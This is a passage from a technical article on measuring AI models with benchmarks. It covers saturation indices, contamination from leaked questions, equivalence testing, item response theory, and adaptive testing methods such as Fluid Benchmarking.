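| Language | 44 English-only benchmarks were more saturated than 16 multilingual ones | The English-only ones were 16 months older on average |
| Who wrote the questions | Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age | Crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall |

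Popularity made no clear difference after adjusting for age. Benchmarks built from templates, in which many questions share one pattern, also did not differ significantly from the rest. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, had five hypotheses. The later version adds a sixth, about templates, counts only four private benchmarks, and includes a new check on how the index handles test size.

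When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects. But part of the effect of size comes from the index's formula. If the first and fifth models score 97% and 95%, the index is 0.95 on a test of 100 items and 0.59 on a test of 10,000. Larger tests do separate models better, but a correlation between size and this index is weak evidence of that.

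### Leaked questions

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a model that has memorized the answers will score too high. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and others that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In another study they cite, GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy.

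Leaked test questions push scores toward the ceiling and narrow the gaps between models. If two models would get 80% and 70% on new questions, but both have memorized half the test, they score 90% and 85%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 5. If only the weaker model has memorized half the test, it scores 85% against the stronger model's 80% and appears to be ahead.

Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that developers learn what kind of question a test contains and train on similar material. Another possible explanation is that models got better, since a test of fixed difficulty becomes too easy for much stronger models even if no questions leak. Keeping questions secret can still make scores more trustworthy, even if it doesn't delay saturation.

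The comparison is also too small to settle the question. If two of four private benchmarks were saturated, the true rate for such benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues' June 2026 slides list the value of private test sets among the myths their study busted, but the data don't support so strong a claim.

### How the index handles test size

Akhtar and colleagues modify the usual standard error in their index by replacing the number of items, n, with its square root, so a test of 14,000 questions counts as if it had 118. They do this to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size.

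Using the square root of the number of questions changes the index greatly on large tests. Suppose the first and fifth models score 92% and 90% on 14,000 questions, roughly the length of MMLU. The gap is 280 questions, or almost six ordinary standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The index is practically zero when calculated with the full number of questions, but 0.75 with the square root, which classifies the benchmark as highly saturated.

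There are good reasons to think ordinary standard errors are too small, but they don't justify using the square root of 14,000 as the sample size, which makes the standard error about 11 times larger. If Messing is right, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

Akhtar and colleagues' sensitivity table shows that only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category when the calculation used the raw number of items. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore depends on the formula as much as on the scores.

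Using the raw number would not fix the index, though. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The index is 0.92 with the square root but about 0.14, or "low" saturation, with the raw number. Yet the one-point gap between these models is not significant, since the threshold on that test is 1.4 points if their results are independent. The models are statistically tied and very close to 100%, which is what Akhtar and colleagues mean by saturation.

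The categories don't match the usual standard of significance. A gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of only 0.02, so even at an index of 0.1, a benchmark's top models don't differ significantly. If five equally able models took a test independently, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 1.6 standard errors of a difference, which gives an index of about 0.07. The square root corrects for this on short tests but overcorrects on long ones. Above about 120 items, the "high" category starts to include benchmarks whose first and fifth models differ significantly.

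For each benchmark, a clearer report would give the gap between the top models' scores, with its margin of error, and how far those scores are from the best estimate of the ceiling after accounting for errors in the answer key.

### Showing that two models are equal

A statistically insignificant gap does not show that two models are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, points out that a small enough test will detect no difference. A developer who wanted to claim equality could therefore use fewer questions.

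Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then assumes that the models differ by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that model A is worse than B by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that A is better by the margin or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

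Suppose two models both score exactly 94% on 198 questions. If their results are independent, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores runs from −3.9 to +3.9 points. That is enough to call them equivalent within 4 points but not within 3. To show that they are within one point of each other, the test would need about 3,050 questions, even with identical scores.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. If two models score 92.0% and 91.2% on 14,000 questions, the gap is statistically significant. But the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the models are equivalent within 2 points.

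A finding that two models are equivalent depends heavily on choosing the margin in advance, because almost any two models are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from its data afterwards, and states that they only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence.

### Eight models within five points

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) used this method on ten AI products in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. They had 47 people put 62 open-ended questions to each product and rate every answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched an expert's reference answer. The raters did not know which product had produced each answer. The researchers converted the ratings to a "deviation" percentage, where 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the lowest rating.

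Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a deviation of 47.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%. The other eight models, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama, all fell between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs among those eight passed the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3 points.

The reported statistics aren't quite consistent. Aledhari and colleagues say they used an unpaired test, but their published confidence intervals are too wide for that test to have produced their results. Even for two models with identical averages, the 90% interval for the difference would have extended more than 3 points either way, so no pair could have passed at the stricter margin. A paired test would be much more precise because the eight products did well and badly on the same questions, with correlations of at least 0.85. Using the published figures, all 28 pairs would pass a paired test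 at 5 points, so the main result probably stands.

A deviation of about 80% corresponds to an average rating of 1.8 on a scale that starts at 1, so the eight products were near the bottom, where a bad answer and a much worse one can both get a 1. Their equivalent ratings could reflect a floor effect instead of equal ability. Aledhari and colleagues list a "methodological boundary" as a possible explanation for the cluster, along with shared training methods and diminishing returns. They also stress that a good answer can get a low rating if it differs from the reference.

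One safeguard is to show that the same measurements can detect a real difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of designs for language models, does this by including a design that clearly falls outside the range in which the others are equivalent. In the study of response drift, Claude and Gemini partly serve this purpose, since the raters separated them from the rest by 28 points. But they scored in the middle of the scale, so their results don't show whether the raters could have separated two weaker products near the bottom. A better check would include answers in that range whose quality is known to differ slightly.

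Any two models that score above 95% on a benchmark are within 5 points of each other, however much their abilities differ. With enough questions, models that score 95.3% and 98.2% would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, although the first makes 2.6 times as many errors as the second. Near the ceiling, it makes more sense to set the margin as a share of the error rate. If two models both score 96%, a margin of a quarter of their error rate is one percentage point, and it would take about 2,100 questions to rule out a difference that large.

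## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

A percentage score depends on the test as well as the test-taker. A model that gets 60% on hard questions may be more capable than one that gets 80% on easy ones. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two effects by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and model B scores 80% on a hard one. A third model, C, scores 80% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. C's two scores are 1.4 logits apart, so if the questions within each test are equally hard, the hard test is 1.4 logits more difficult than the easy one. B is therefore about 1.4 logits more able than A, although the two never answered the same question.

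The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version of the theory in 1960, in a book on intelligence and attainment tests. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, had worked on a more general version in the 1950s, and Allan Birnbaum put that version in its usual logistic form in 1968. IRT came into wide use in the late 1970s and 1980s, when more researchers had the computing power for it. Exams such as the GRE, a graduate admissions test, now rely on it, and researchers were applying it to language benchmarks by 2016.

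### The curve of an item

Each item has its own logistic curve. IRT models differ in how many features of the curve can vary from item to item.

| Model | Formula | What can vary between items |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) | Difficulty |
| Two-parameter | P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | Difficulty and discrimination |
| Three-parameter | P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | The same, plus a lower limit |
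| Four-parameter | P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | The same, plus an upper limit |

In the Rasch model, a harder item has the same S-shaped curve as an easier one, but shifted to the right. The curves never cross, so the harder of two items is harder for every model.

The second parameter, a, sets how steep the curve is. A sharp item with a = 2 and a blunt one with a = 0.5 can both have a difficulty of 0. A model with an ability of −1 then has a 12% chance of answering the sharp item correctly and a 38% chance on the blunt one. At an ability of +1, the chances are 88% and 62%. The two curves cross at 0, so the sharp item is harder than the blunt one for models below that ability and easier for models above it.

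The lower limit, c, raises the left end of the curve. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between c and 100%. If c is 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, that halfway point is 62.5%.

Barton and Lord added the upper limit, d, in 1981 because able people sometimes make careless mistakes. This limit lowers the right end of the curve. Wrong answer keys also lower that end, and Land and Bikel used d to find them.

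The choice between one and two parameters determines whether a percentage is a sufficient summary. Under the one-parameter Rasch model, two test-takers who get the same number of items right on the same test always receive the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so their estimates can differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, concludes that evaluators should check whether the Rasch model fits before they trust an average score.

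Suppose a test has five of the sharp items and five of the blunt ones. Model A gets four sharp items and two blunt ones right, and model B gets two sharp and four blunt. Both score 60%, but A's estimated ability is 0.57 and B's is −0.05. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories behind AI evaluations, points out that ability in this sense differs from accuracy.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that models with similar average scores on MMLU's government and politics questions received different ability estimates. The results fell into bands that partly followed model family, and models derived from those of the French company Mistral largely formed their own band.

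Followers of Rasch would discard items that don't fit the one-parameter model, to keep the simpler scoring. Other testers prefer to keep those items and add the discrimination parameter, because differences in discrimination are useful information.

### Fitting the curves to a table of results

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Given values for the abilities and item parameters, the formula gives the probability of each result in the table, which is P for a right answer and 1 − P for a wrong one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, the chance of seeing exactly this table if those values were true. Fitting means searching for the values that maximize the likelihood.

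Joint maximum likelihood, the most direct method, starts from rough guesses, such as the log-odds of each model's score. It adjusts the abilities with the item parameters held fixed, then adjusts the item parameters with the abilities held fixed, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the Rasch model, the first step sets each model's ability so that its expected number of right answers equals the number it got, and the second sets each item's difficulty so that the expected number of models that pass it equals the number that did.

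Fitting the model can produce a solution that isn't the best one. The two-parameter formula multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and ability, so the likelihood can have several peaks. Land and Bikel estimated the abilities first and the items afterwards, partly because they had about 80,000 parameters to fit.

Joint estimation is also biased. Every new test-taker adds an ability to estimate, so errors in the item parameters don't disappear as the number of test-takers grows. The tutorial *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* warns that discrimination estimates are affected most. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this problem by treating abilities as draws from a population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution. It calculates how probable each possible ability is, given a model's answers, and averages over all of them when it updates the item parameters. Truong and Koyejo (2025),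 in *AI Measurement Science*, nonetheless find that the joint method works well in practice on benchmarks with more than 100 questions.

The data also don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Testers set both the zero and the unit by convention. Land and Bikel, for example, set the average ability close to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1.

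### How much an item's result narrows the estimate

Fisher information measures how much an item's result narrows the estimate of ability. For the two-parameter model, the derivation takes a few lines. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the likelihood of that result is

ℓ = y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

When ability rises, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P). The log-likelihood therefore changes at the rate

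dℓ/dθ = a(y − P)

The average of this slope is zero, because y equals P on average. Fisher information is the variance of the slope. The variance of y is P(1 − P), so

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total.

An item is most informative when the model passes it half the time, where P(1 − P) is 0.25. When the model passes it 98% of the time, P(1 − P) is 0.0196, about one thirteenth as much. The table shows the effect for tests made of identical items with a = 1.

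| Chance of passing each item | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items (logits) | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.23 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.71 | 1,276 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

Percentage scores are less noisy near the ceiling, but they rise less with each logit of ability. At a pass rate of 98%, the standard error on 100 items is 1.4 points, but the score rises by only about 2 points per logit, compared with 25 in the middle of the curve. The standard error is therefore equivalent to about 0.7 logits.

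Discrimination is squared in the formula, so for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, an item with a = 2 gives as much information as four items with a = 1. This advantage holds only near that difficulty. For a model two logits above it, the item with a = 2 gives less information than one with a = 1 (0.07 against 0.10), because the model almost always passes it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calculated the information in each item of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for a simulated model that improves during training. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. Adaptive tests choose questions by how informative they are at the model's estimated ability.

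Guessing and faulty answer keys both reduce the information an item provides about a model's ability. With a guessing floor of 25%, an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability provides 40% less information than it would without guessing. At high pass rates, a cap on the chance of success removes more information than guessing does. If careless mistakes or faulty keys cap that chance at 97%, an item that a model passes 95% of the time provides about one sixth of the information that an item with the same pass rate would provide without the cap.

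### Perfect scores

A model that passes every item has no finite maximum-likelihood ability estimate. If it answers 100 items of difficulty 0 correctly, the likelihood is 0.8% at an ability of 3 logits, 51% at 5, 91% at 7 and more than 99% at 10, and it keeps rising as ability increases. The results show only that the model's ability is probably well above the difficulty of the items.

Testers usually get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption about how ability is distributed before they see any results. A common choice is a bell curve centred on 0. The estimate is then the ability that maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior, and for a perfect score it depends on how wide the prior is. The next table gives the estimates for two models on the same 100 items, with a = 1.

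| Standard deviation of the prior | Ability with 98 right | Ability with 100 right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| No prior | 3.9 | Infinite | Infinite |

Truong and Koyejo give 1 as the standard choice, which produces the smallest gap in the table. The prior pulls estimates toward the average model, most strongly where the results carry the least information. An IRT scale with a narrow prior can therefore make the best models look closer together than they are, which is the problem people use IRT to solve. Harder items are a better remedy because even the top models get some of them wrong.

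Items have the same problem. An item's best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity if every model passes it and plus infinity if every model fails it. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because all the generative models had given the same answer.

### What "twice the gap" means

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine how far apart two abilities are. If models A, B and C have abilities of 0, 1 and 3 logits, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B on the logit scale.

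We can also replace every ability θ with e^θ and every difficulty b with e^b. The models' abilities become 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so the second gap is now about ten times the first. On this scale, the chance of success is ability divided by the sum of ability and difficulty. This gives exactly the same probabilities as the Rasch model, so no test result could favour one scale over the other.

A third scale could report each ability as the chance of passing an item of difficulty 0. The models then score 50%, 73% and 95%, and the two gaps are almost equal.

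The same is true of any transformation that keeps the models in order, as long as every item's curve changes to match. The results determine the order of the abilities, but their spacing depends on the chosen shape of the curve. A claim that one laboratory's lead is "twice the gap" it was last year therefore needs a unit. On the Rasch scale, a gap of one logit multiplies the odds of success on every item by 2.7, and a gap of two logits multiplies them by 7.4. In the two-parameter model, the multiplier also depends on the item's discrimination, a, so a one-logit gap multiplies the odds by 7.4 if a = 2 and by 1.6 if a = 0.5. None of these figures measures how much more useful the better model is or how much more research it took.

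The claim that one model is "twice as able" as another is even harder to defend, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. Arena ratings have the same limitation because they come from the Rasch formula, with an opponent's strength replacing an item's difficulty.

Stanford AIMS Lab makes a stronger case for the Rasch scale. If ability and difficulty combine by addition and subtraction, only shifting or uniformly stretching the scale preserves that structure, and neither changes the ratio of two gaps. For people, the additive structure is an assumption, because nobody can answer the same question afresh many times. But testers can put the same question to an AI model hundreds of times, estimate its probability of answering correctly, and check whether the structure holds.

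One such check uses three models and three items. Suppose model 1 does better on item 2 than model 2 does on item 1, and model 2 does better on item 3 than model 3 does on item 2. If an additive scale exists, model 1 must also do better on item 3 than model 3 does on item 1. If the results violate this condition by more than chance would explain, no additive scale fits those models and items.

Passing the test would justify a benchmark's use of a logit scale, which few benchmarks have done. However, a scale on which ability and difficulty multiply would fit just as well, so choosing to add them is still a convention. The AIMS Lab chapter adds that a benchmark could pass while measuring how much a model had memorized.

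### Few models, many of them related

AI evaluations usually have more questions than models, whereas a large school exam has far more candidates than questions. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their curves to the results of 102 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates the difficulty of items in non-agentic benchmarks from just 12 models, though it uses models of widely different ability and checks the effect of leaving each one out.

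More questions improve the estimates of ability, but estimates of the items depend mainly on the number of models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the uncertainty about items fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

The shortage is worst for the items that matter most at the frontier. Suppose 100 models try a hard item, and ten of them have a 50% chance of passing while the other 90 have a 2% chance. Even if testers knew every model's ability exactly and a = 1, the standard error of the item's difficulty would be about 0.5 logits. It would be 0.2 logits if all 100 models had a 50% chance.

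Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran the largest test of how much this matters. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated artificial results under 18,000 sets of conditions, and checked the estimates from four fitting methods against the known true values. The classical methods were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the size but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

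One of the four methods was the kind of neural network that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used in *Lost in Benchmarks?* to analyse 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found large and varied weaknesses in the benchmarks' measurement quality. Some of those weaknesses could come from the fitting method, so the analysis would be worth repeating with a different one.

The number of models also overstates the evidence, because two versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes and the second adds little. Land and Bikel therefore chose their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Item difficulties estimated from these models may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger.

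### More than one ability

The usual item response models assume that a single ability explains all of a test-taker's results. An AI model that is good at mathematics and bad at programming breaks this assumption when a benchmark contains both. Its ability estimate is then a blend of the two skills, influenced most by the items with the highest discrimination. Two AI models can get the same estimate even though one is far better at mathematics and the other is far better at programming.

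Takayama and Shimizu fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately and looked for signs that it measured more than one ability. In high school psychology, a single pattern accounted for 64% of the variation in results. In abstract algebra it accounted for only 26%, and a second pattern was more than half as strong as the first. Of the 270 items in high school mathematics, 121 had a discrimination of zero, so they did not separate the models. Most of these models were weak at mathematics, so the items may not be flawed. The median difficulty of the remaining items was 2.3 standard deviations above the average model's ability, which suggests a floor effect.

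Other evidence favours a single ability. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), models' estimated abilities correlate strongly across most of the benchmarks that developers use during pretraining. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they allowed for several abilities within a benchmark. But fitting one ability across all six benchmarks also worsened their results, so they gave each benchmark its own scale.

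A strong correlation between skills across models of all sizes is weak evidence about the best few. Almost every skill improves together from tiny models to large ones, but the leading models are close in general ability, so their specialities account for more of the difference between them.

Researchers can test the assumption with item factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose results rise and fall together. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends it for checking whether a benchmark reflects the intended skill or something irrelevant, such as answer format. The analysis needs each model's result on each item, which many developers don't publish.

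### Items that depend on each other

IRT multiplies the probabilities of separate results, which is correct only if the results are independent once ability is known. Related questions, such as several about one passage, violate this assumption and make the calculated standard error too small, as they do for percentage scores. If a test of 100 items consists of 20 groups of five, and a model always passes or fails a whole group, the test provides only as much information as 20 independent items. At a 50% pass rate, the true standard error is 0.45 logits, while the formula gives 0.2.

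The standard correction is a testlet model, which gives each test-taker a small separate adjustment for each group of related items. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies one to models that mark students' answers. The researchers also ran a check that would suit any IRT analysis. They generated artificial results from the fitted model, fitted the model again to those results, and compared the new estimates with the originals. If the two disagree, there is too little data to support the estimates. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the artificial results follow the model's assumptions and real ones may not.

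### Using answer probabilities as well as right and wrong

A table of ones and zeros treats a right answer that a model gave 55% probability the same as one that it gave 99%. In November 2026, Takayama and Shimizu described a method called fractional-response IRT, which keeps this information. For a multiple-choice question, many models can report a probability for each option. The method takes the probability of the correct option, q, and fits the two-parameter curve by maximizing the sum of

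q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

over the whole table. For models that report only an answer, q is 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to the ordinary log-likelihood. Both kinds of model therefore end up on one scale.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, probabilities were less noisy than right-or-wrong results, so fewer models were needed to estimate the items. Adding 50 models that reported probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding models with right-or-wrong results to a group that reported probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier data equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how much noise the simulated probabilities contained, an amount the researchers chose without measuring the noise in real models.

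Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to MMLU results for 6,544 models from two public collections. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard recorded probabilities, while Stanford's HELM recorded only whether answers were right. The 22 models in both collections tended to get higher ability estimates from the HELM data. Most of the difference probably comes from the type of data. A model that gives the right option a 60% probability on every question scores 60% when its probabilities are averaged, but 100% when its answers are marked right or wrong. When Takayama and Shimizu counted each model's most probable option as its answer, the leaderboard's accuracy came much closer to HELM's. The method assumes that both kinds of data have the same average for a model of a given ability, and here they did not.

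Near the ceiling, probabilities could in principle separate two models that get every question right, if one gives the correct options 90% probability and the other gives them 99%. But a difference in confidence may reflect training style more than ability. The method is also hardest to use on the strongest models. Some companies don't release the probabilities, and models that reason before they answer have no simple probability for each option at the start, so the table still contains only ones and zeros for these models.

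## Getting more information from existing tests

The obvious remedy for a ceiling effect is a harder test, but writing one takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from existing questions. One is to give each model only the questions that best reveal its ability. Another is to study how a model reached its right answers, instead of just counting them.

### How an adaptive test works

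An adaptive test chooses each next item according to the current estimate of the test-taker's ability. Medical and nursing licensing exams for people work this way, as Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build an item bank. Testers collect many models' results and fit a curve to each item, which gives its difficulty and discrimination.
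2. Choose a starting estimate for the new model, usually the average ability, 0.
3. Give the model the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate. If all items discriminate equally well, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
4. Update the estimate, using all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit or the model has answered a set number of items.

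Suppose a bank has five items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits, each with a discrimination of 1. The tester starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Estimate before | Difficulty of item chosen | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 1.04 | 1 | Right | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 1.80 | 2 | Wrong | 1.28 | 1.06 |

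A model with an ability of 1.28 would pass the two remaining items, the easiest ones, 91% and 96% of the time. Together they would reduce the standard error only from 1.06 to 1.00, while a single new item with a difficulty of 1.28 would reduce it to 0.94. After three answers, the estimate is still very uncertain, and reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 44 well-matched items.

An adaptive test asks fewer questions, but it can't provide more information than the whole question bank. If a tester can ask two leading models all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, asking only the best 40 will not separate them any better. Asking those 40 many times in place of the skipped questions could help, since repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's answers.

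### From shortened tests to Fluid Benchmarking

The first methods of this kind for language models gave every model the same short test. tinyBenchmarks (2024) groups similar items, picks about 100 representatives per benchmark and predicts the full score from them. metabench (2025) fits item response models to the results of more than 5,000 language models and keeps the most informative items from six benchmarks, as Takayama and Shimizu describe.

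Hofmann and colleagues argued that no fixed selection of questions can suit both a weak model and a strong one. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the procedure above to select questions for each model. They tested it on models during pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text, because developers repeatedly evaluate partly trained versions, called checkpoints. They used 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models, which had 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ARC Challenge (science questions), GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (common sense).

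Hofmann and colleagues measured evaluation quality in three ways. For validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill, and recorded how many places the prediction was off. For variance, they added up the size of every rise and fall in a model's score during training and divided by the overall change, so a steady rise would give about 1. For saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between training progress and score, which is 1 if the score never stops rising.

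| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage score | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Error in predicted rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variance (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variance | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Variance | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
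| Correlation with training progress (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with training progress | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with training progress | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Most of the gain in validity came from scoring the answers with IRT, which also works with randomly chosen items. Adaptive item selection mainly made the scores steadier. With 500 items, it no longer improved validity much, but it still halved the variance.

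The earlier methods did almost as well as Fluid Benchmarking on validity. With 100 items, tinyBenchmarks was off by 9.8 places and Fluid Benchmarking by 8.7, while metabench and Fluid Benchmarking were almost equal at about 143 items. But tinyBenchmarks had a variance of 30.5, which was five times that of Fluid Benchmarking and higher than that of 100 random items. Fluid Benchmarking also beat Anchor Points, which also picks representative items, and two methods that make benchmarks harder by filtering out easy questions.

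Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty questions, because these tend to distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models. Random sets of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in adaptive sets. When Hofmann and colleagues set the test to stop once it reached a fixed precision, it used about 20 HellaSwag items for one model early in training and more than 80 midway through.

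In the result most relevant to ceiling effects, OLMo2-7B's percentage score on HellaSwag stopped improving consistently in the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability kept rising. A model can therefore make real progress while its score stays flat. However, this experiment compared versions of one small model, and their order was already known. Separating two leading models from different companies is harder because nobody knows in advance which is better.

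### How much the newer methods save

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a similar method with an item bank based on more than 3,000 models. ATLAS gives each model at least 30 items and stops when the ability estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 items and came within 0.16 units of the ability estimated from the whole bank. With 100 random items, the average error was 0.24.

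The advantage was smaller when Li and colleagues converted abilities back into percentages. On HellaSwag, the 41 adaptive items gave an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, 48 adaptive items gave an error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.1 for 100 random items. Getting similar accuracy from less than half as many questions is useful for sorting thousands of models, but an error of two points is larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

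Claims of much larger savings usually compare a short test with a full benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 models on medical questions and needed an average of 37 items per model from a bank of 2,815, a reduction of almost 99%. In their simulation, an adaptive test needed 58 items to reach the same precision as 89 randomly selected ones. So most of the reduction came from accepting a less precise estimate than the full bank gives, and a smaller part came from choosing the items well.

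Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive tests put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is hard to believe, because many neighbouring models are less than 0.05 apart and each adaptive estimate has a standard error of about 0.3. Random error should have swapped many of them. There may be an error in the reported estimates.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) is more directly useful for near-ties. Its method handles graded scores, such as ratings of a summary, as well as right-or-wrong answers. After a short first round, it concentrates on neighbouring models whose order is still uncertain. It stops when it has separated them with the chosen confidence or used up its budget. If the budget runs out first, it can report a tie. The method used 2% of the items, and 99% of its confident orderings were correct. These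 figures exclude the work of building the item bank, and the method saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations.

Several other methods published in 2026 try to make calibration cheaper:

- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, choose items from models' internal states and need results from as few as ten earlier models.
- *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects items from the wording of the questions alone, without any earlier results.
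- *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) replaces item response theory with standard statistical tools, and keeps 5% to 15% of a benchmark.
- *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) keeps the questions as they are, and decides during the test when there are enough results.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies fixed and adaptive short tests to safety benchmarks and predicts models' performance using only 1% to 3% of the questions. A 2026 survey, *Are We Testing Too Much?*, covers the field.

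### Where adaptive testing fails

Adaptive testing can't measure ability far above the difficulty of the hardest good item in its bank. If the model in the five-item example had also passed the item with a difficulty of 2, its estimated ability would have risen to about 2.5. The bank would then have had no harder item to distinguish an ability of 3 from one of 6.

Zheng and colleagues' item bank has this problem. Its items come from a Chinese exam for medical students, and the hardest has a difficulty of 1.44, while the best models have abilities above 2. OpenAI's o1 needed 73 items, while GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 23. On a well-matched adaptive test, any model would get about 50% of its items right, but o1 got 90% right.

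A bank can also contain very hard items whose relative difficulty is unknown. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items that no model in the calibration group solved get the same maximum difficulty. A much better new model would quickly reach these items, and there would then be no basis for choosing among them or for deciding how much credit each one deserves.

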